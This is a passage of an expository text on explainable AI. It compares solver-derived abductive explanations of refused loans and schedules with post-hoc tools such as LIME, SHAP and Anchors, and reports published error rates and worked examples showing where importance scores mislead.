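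People also differ in what they count as an explanation. In *Abstraction for Zooming-In to Unsolvability Reasons of Grid-Cell Problems* (2019), researchers asked ten doctoral students in computer science to mark the parts of a grid that made a puzzle unsolvable. Some instead marked a change that would make it solvable, which is a correction rather than the conflict the researchers expected.

### Solver-derived and post-hoc explanations before the same users

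None of these experiments showed the same users a solver-derived explanation and a post-hoc one. In the 2022 study, participants saw either goal conflicts or no explanation, and in the 2026 study both groups' answers came from the same solver-derived sets. Vasileiou and Yeoh compared a solver-based system with a language model working alone, but they judged the answers themselves.

*Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019) comes closer. The researchers showed crowd workers a dialogue in which one person explains why a delivery plan cannot follow a suggestion. Some explanations identified something that every plan would have to achieve but none could. Others listed sample plans and the reason each one failed. Of 39 valid responses, 37 favoured a concise explanation over the list of failures.

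Going through sample plans resembles how Khan's post-hoc layer examines one imaging pass at a time. But the failures in the list were real, so the study tested whether people like short explanations. It could not show whether they would notice a plausible reason that was false or incomplete.

A direct comparison would have to measure more than which explanation people prefer, because a wrong explanation can be as short and well written as a right one. With the machine job, for example, researchers could give one group the minimal infeasible set and another the post-hoc reason, ask everyone which change they would pay for, and use the solver to check whether that change gets the job accepted.

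## Refused loans: the same comparison for classifiers

Researchers have used solvers to check post-hoc reasons on a large scale, but for classifiers rather than schedules, and without any users. A classifier is a program that puts each case into a category, such as a good or bad credit risk. It learns from past cases and has no plan to optimise. But researchers can write many classifiers as constraints, and a refused loan then has minimal infeasible sets, as the refused machine job did.

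### Turning a verdict into a conflict

A classifier's inputs, such as an applicant's age or income, are its features. To explain a verdict, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, build a model that has no solution. It contains:

- one constraint for each of the applicant's feature values
- the classifier itself, written as constraints
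- a demand for a different verdict, which acts as the request constraint

The classifier gives each applicant exactly one verdict, so these constraints cannot all hold. A deletion filter keeps the classifier and the demand fixed and tests the feature values one at a time. The feature values that remain form an abductive explanation. Together they guarantee the verdict whatever the applicant's other features are, and removing any one of them would lose that guarantee.

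Suppose a bank approves people who have no missed payments and have either a job or savings. Let m, j and s equal 1 for someone with a missed payment, a job and savings respectively, and let a equal 1 if the bank approves the loan. Two constraints matter for a refusal:

a ≤ 1 − m and a ≤ j + s.

An applicant has a missed payment, no job and no savings, so m = 1, j = 0 and s = 0. Requiring a = 1 makes the model infeasible, and there are two minimal sets of facts that do this. The missed payment alone is enough under the first constraint, and having neither a job nor savings is enough under the second. As with the satellite orders, the filter returns only one of the two sets, depending on which fact it tests first.

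Her correction sets are {missed payment, no job} and {missed payment, no savings}. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) calls such sets contrastive explanations.

Real classifiers need many more constraints. Boosted trees, a common choice for credit decisions, add up scores from many small decision trees and output the category with the highest total. Each path through a tree becomes a constraint of the form "if the applicant has savings, this tree contributes 0.05". In a typical neural network, each unit outputs a weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, so it needs a yes-or-no variable to record which case applies. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) gives the construction for ordinary mixed-integer solvers.

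### Reasons estimated from samples

LIME, SHAP and Anchors are post-hoc methods that send inputs to the classifier and study its outputs, so they work even when the lender keeps the classifier secret. Financial firms use LIME and SHAP widely, according to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a paper on credit risk.

LIME makes many altered copies of an applicant, gets the classifier's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum of the features to the results. It reports the features with the largest weights as the reasons. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) points out that LIME does not ensure that this sum matches the classifier's output, even for the applicant herself. The copies are random, so a second run may produce different reasons.

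SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total fairly among players. It measures how the classifier's average output changes as features take the applicant's values one after another, then averages each feature's effect over every possible sequence. In the bank example, three of the eight possible combinations of facts lead to approval. If all eight are equally common, the average approval rate is 3/8, and SHAP divides the drop from 3/8 to zero among the applicant's three facts. It attributes 5/24 to the missed payment and 2/24 each to the lack of a job and the lack of savings. A reader cannot tell from these scores that the missed payment is enough by itself for rejection, or that the other two facts are enough only together. Exact scores take exponential time to compute, so SHAP usually estimates them from samples. *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR*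 (2025) describes one way to do this, using weighted regression.

Anchors looks for a short rule that nearly always leads to the same verdict. *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* gives the example of a classifier that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000, for which Anchors might return "white and male". A rule's precision is the share of matching cases that get the same verdict. Anchors estimates precision by sampling and guarantees only that it is probably above a chosen level, so a rule may have exceptions.

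### Fifteen thousand decisions

In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) measured how often such reasons fail to guarantee the verdict. They tested LIME and Anchors on five well-known datasets. For each dataset, they trained a boosted-tree model with 50 trees per category, each at most three questions deep.

Checking whether an explanation is correct takes one call to the solver. The researchers fixed only the facts that the explanation cited and had the solver search for a case with a different verdict. If it found one, the explanation was incorrect. If it found none, they tried removing facts, and the explanation was redundant if it was still correct without one of them.

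For example, a toy classifier of animals labels a pit viper a reptile, and Anchors explained the label by the animal's lack of hair, milk, teeth and fins. A toad also lacks all four, but the classifier labels it an amphibian. A minimal explanation of the pit viper's label needs six facts: no feathers, no milk, no fins, no legs, a backbone and a tail.

Ignatiev's *Towards Trustable Explainable AI* later added results for SHAP. The table gives percentages of all explanations, and those not counted in it were both correct and minimal.

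| Prediction | Cases | LIME incorrect | LIME redundant | Anchors incorrect | Anchors redundant | SHAP incorrect | SHAP redundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad loans, Lending Club | 4,414 | 24.0 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 2.5 |
| Credit risk, Germany | 1,000 | 85.3 | 14.6 | 99.7 | 0.2 | 63.0 | 37.0 |
| Income above $50,000 | 5,579 | 61.3 | 7.9 | 80.5 | 1.6 | 70.7 | 10.2 |
| Reoffending, North Carolina | 3,696 | 94.1 | 4.6 | 99.4 | 0.4 | 85.9 | 7.9 |
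| Reoffending, COMPAS data | 778 | 71.9 | 20.6 | 84.4 | 1.7 | 60.4 | 27.8 |

The two credit datasets gave opposite results, probably because Lending Club verdicts depend on far fewer facts. For Lending Club, Anchors cited 1.3 facts on average and a minimal explanation needed 1.4. For German credit, Anchors cited 2.2 of the 21 features, while a minimal explanation needed nine and even the smallest possible explanations averaged 6.3. Two facts would not account for a German credit refusal, though the applicant might well prefer them to nine.

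The test is strict because a single exception among all possible combinations of features makes an explanation incorrect. None of the three tools guarantees that there are no exceptions. LIME also produces weights rather than a set of sufficient facts, so the researchers had to set the number of facts it returned. They used the size of a known minimal explanation.

Narodytska and colleagues instead tested Anchors by its own standard, precision. They trained small neural networks on three of the datasets and used a program that estimates how many solutions a set of constraints has. For rules with a reported precision of about 99%, they estimated average precision at 67% for income, 75% for reoffending and 87% for loans. Counting only cases similar to the one explained raised these averages to 81%, 80% and 92%. The rules therefore had many more exceptions than the reported precision implied,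 though the counts give rare combinations of features as much weight as common ones.

These experiments are seven years old, but lenders still have good reason to use the kind of classifier that was tested. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* reports that random forests and boosted trees outperformed every neural network in its tests on credit data.

### Applicants who could not exist

A counterexample matters less if no real person could match it. Suppose the only savings the bank counts are in a workplace scheme, so nobody without a job has any. "No job" is then enough to explain the refusal. A solver that isn't told that savings require a job will add "no savings" to exclude the counterexample of an applicant with savings but no job. Requiring explanations to hold in impossible cases therefore makes them longer, and makes shorter explanations from other tools look wrong.

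Ignatiev accepts that some possible inputs may be irrelevant, and notes that the solver can exclude them. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) did this on 62 datasets by adding background knowledge that rules out unrealistic inputs. The share of correct explanations was mostly above 80% for SHAP, 60% for Anchors and 40% for LIME. The datasets and classifiers differed from those of 2019, so the improvement does not come from the background knowledge alone. Still, the earlier error rates overstate how often these tools would mislead people about realistic cases. Most of the correct explanations contained unnecessary facts.

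Impossible applicants also cause problems for LIME and SHAP, which may include them in their samples. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* warns that this lets a dishonest lender fool both tools. The lender could, for instance, build a classifier that discriminates only when the applicant is realistic.

### Larger networks

Boosted trees are easy to encode, but large neural networks are much harder. Recent research has mostly used image classifiers, whose features are pixels. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) speeds up the search by discarding many pixels at once. Two pixels that could each be discarded alone may matter together, as the concert and the wedding did, so the method calculates a limit on the combined effect of all the discarded pixels.

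For one network that recognises traffic signs, an earlier method called VeriX+ took 185 seconds on average and returned minimal explanations of about 338 pixels. FAME took 7.4 seconds and returned explanations of about 322 pixels. FAME does not guarantee minimality at this stage, but a set with a few unnecessary pixels can still be smaller than a different minimal set. Proving minimality brought FAME's total time to 138 seconds.

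*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) studies a network of about 230,000 units that reads handwritten digits. Many checks on such a network run out of time, and the usual method then keeps the pixel in the explanation, as Chinneck recommends for constraints. In one example, the explanation covered so much of the image that the reader learned little from it. The paper's alternative marks the unresolved pixels separately from those for which the program found a change that alters the verdict. In the example, the pixels with a known change cover a small area and show how the digit could turn into another.

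Both papers also give a weaker guarantee. It holds only if no pixel changes by more than a fixed amount, whereas the bank's explanation holds whatever values the other features have.

### What an importance score measures

SHAP's defenders can reply that it answers a different question. An abductive explanation gives facts that are enough for a verdict, while SHAP divides the difference between this output and the average one. A lender might want that, for example to see how heavily its classifier relies on age. But the two are easy to confuse, as an example from Létoffé and colleagues shows. A model has two yes-or-no features:

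| First feature | Second feature | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

When both features equal 1, the output is 1. The first feature guarantees this output, and the second makes no difference. Yet SHAP gives the first feature a score of 0 and the second a score of 0.25.

The average over the four possible inputs is 0.75. Fixing the first feature at 1 raises the average to 1, a gain of 0.25. But if the second feature is already fixed at 1, the average is 1.25, and fixing the first lowers it to 1, a loss of 0.25. The gain and the loss cancel out, so the first feature scores 0. SHAP's arithmetic is correct, but a score of 0 does not mean that the feature did not matter. *The Explanation Game* (2025) traces the problem to the averages, which include outputs for inputs unrelated to the case, such as the −0.5 here. Someone who changes those outputs can change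 the scores at will. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) warns that the scores may also depend on how the data represent a feature such as age.

Létoffé and colleagues propose a corrected score. It gives a group of features a value of 1 if the group guarantees the verdict and 0 if it does not, then divides the credit as SHAP does. For the refused loan, the missed payment gets 2/3 and the other two facts get 1/6 each, the same ranking as SHAP's. On 11 datasets, they compared their tool's ranking of the top five features with SHAP's, on a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for a perfect match. Average agreement was close to zero for handwritten digits, but 0.37 for the income data and 0.84 for iris flowers, so their conclusion that there is essentially no correlation is too sweeping. These tests also checked the guarantee only on a sample of inputs, because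 checking every input would have taken too long for complex classifiers.

Even for very simple classifiers, deciding whether a feature belongs to at least one abductive explanation is NP-hard. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) concludes that no score that is zero for exactly the irrelevant features can be computed quickly in general.

Scores can also help when a verdict has many abductive explanations. Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, argue that one explanation may not be enough and that a full list may be incomprehensible, so they combine the explanations into a score for each feature. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) describes one such score, based on how often a feature appears in the explanations. For the refused loan, each of the three facts appears in one of the two explanations,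 so all three get the same score, even though the missed payment is enough on its own for a refusal.

### What carries over to optimisers

An optimiser already has a constraint model, so nobody has to encode one, and the explanation comes from the same constraints that produced the decision. The problem of impossible applicants also largely disappears, because a scheduler's constraints already exclude impossible plans. A customer who asks why her job was refused needs an answer that covers every remaining plan.

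The 2019 check would also work for schedules, as long as the post-hoc layer names particular constraints. A researcher would put the cited constraints into a model with the request and the general rules, then run one feasibility check. If the model is infeasible, the post-hoc reason is sound, even if a certificate for the same refusal lists a different conflict. Khan's comparison did not allow for this. If the model is feasible, the solver returns a counterexample in the form of a plan that satisfies every cited constraint and still includes the request.

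Ignatiev and colleagues also repair incorrect explanations, using a deletion filter that tries removing the uncited facts first. For a schedule, the same routine would return a minimal infeasible set that tends to keep much of the original reason, so a company could correct its post-hoc explanations without replacing the tool that generates them.

The error rates do not carry over, because they come from different tools and different decisions. The reasons for refusal also differ. A classifier judges each applicant separately, so an abductive explanation contains only facts about that applicant, whereas the machine shop refused a job partly because of other customers' bookings. If the bank had a fixed sum to lend and chose the best applicants, a refusal could depend on who else had applied. Facts about one applicant alone could not then explain the refusal, and the bank would have to include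 the other applications and the lending limit in the model.
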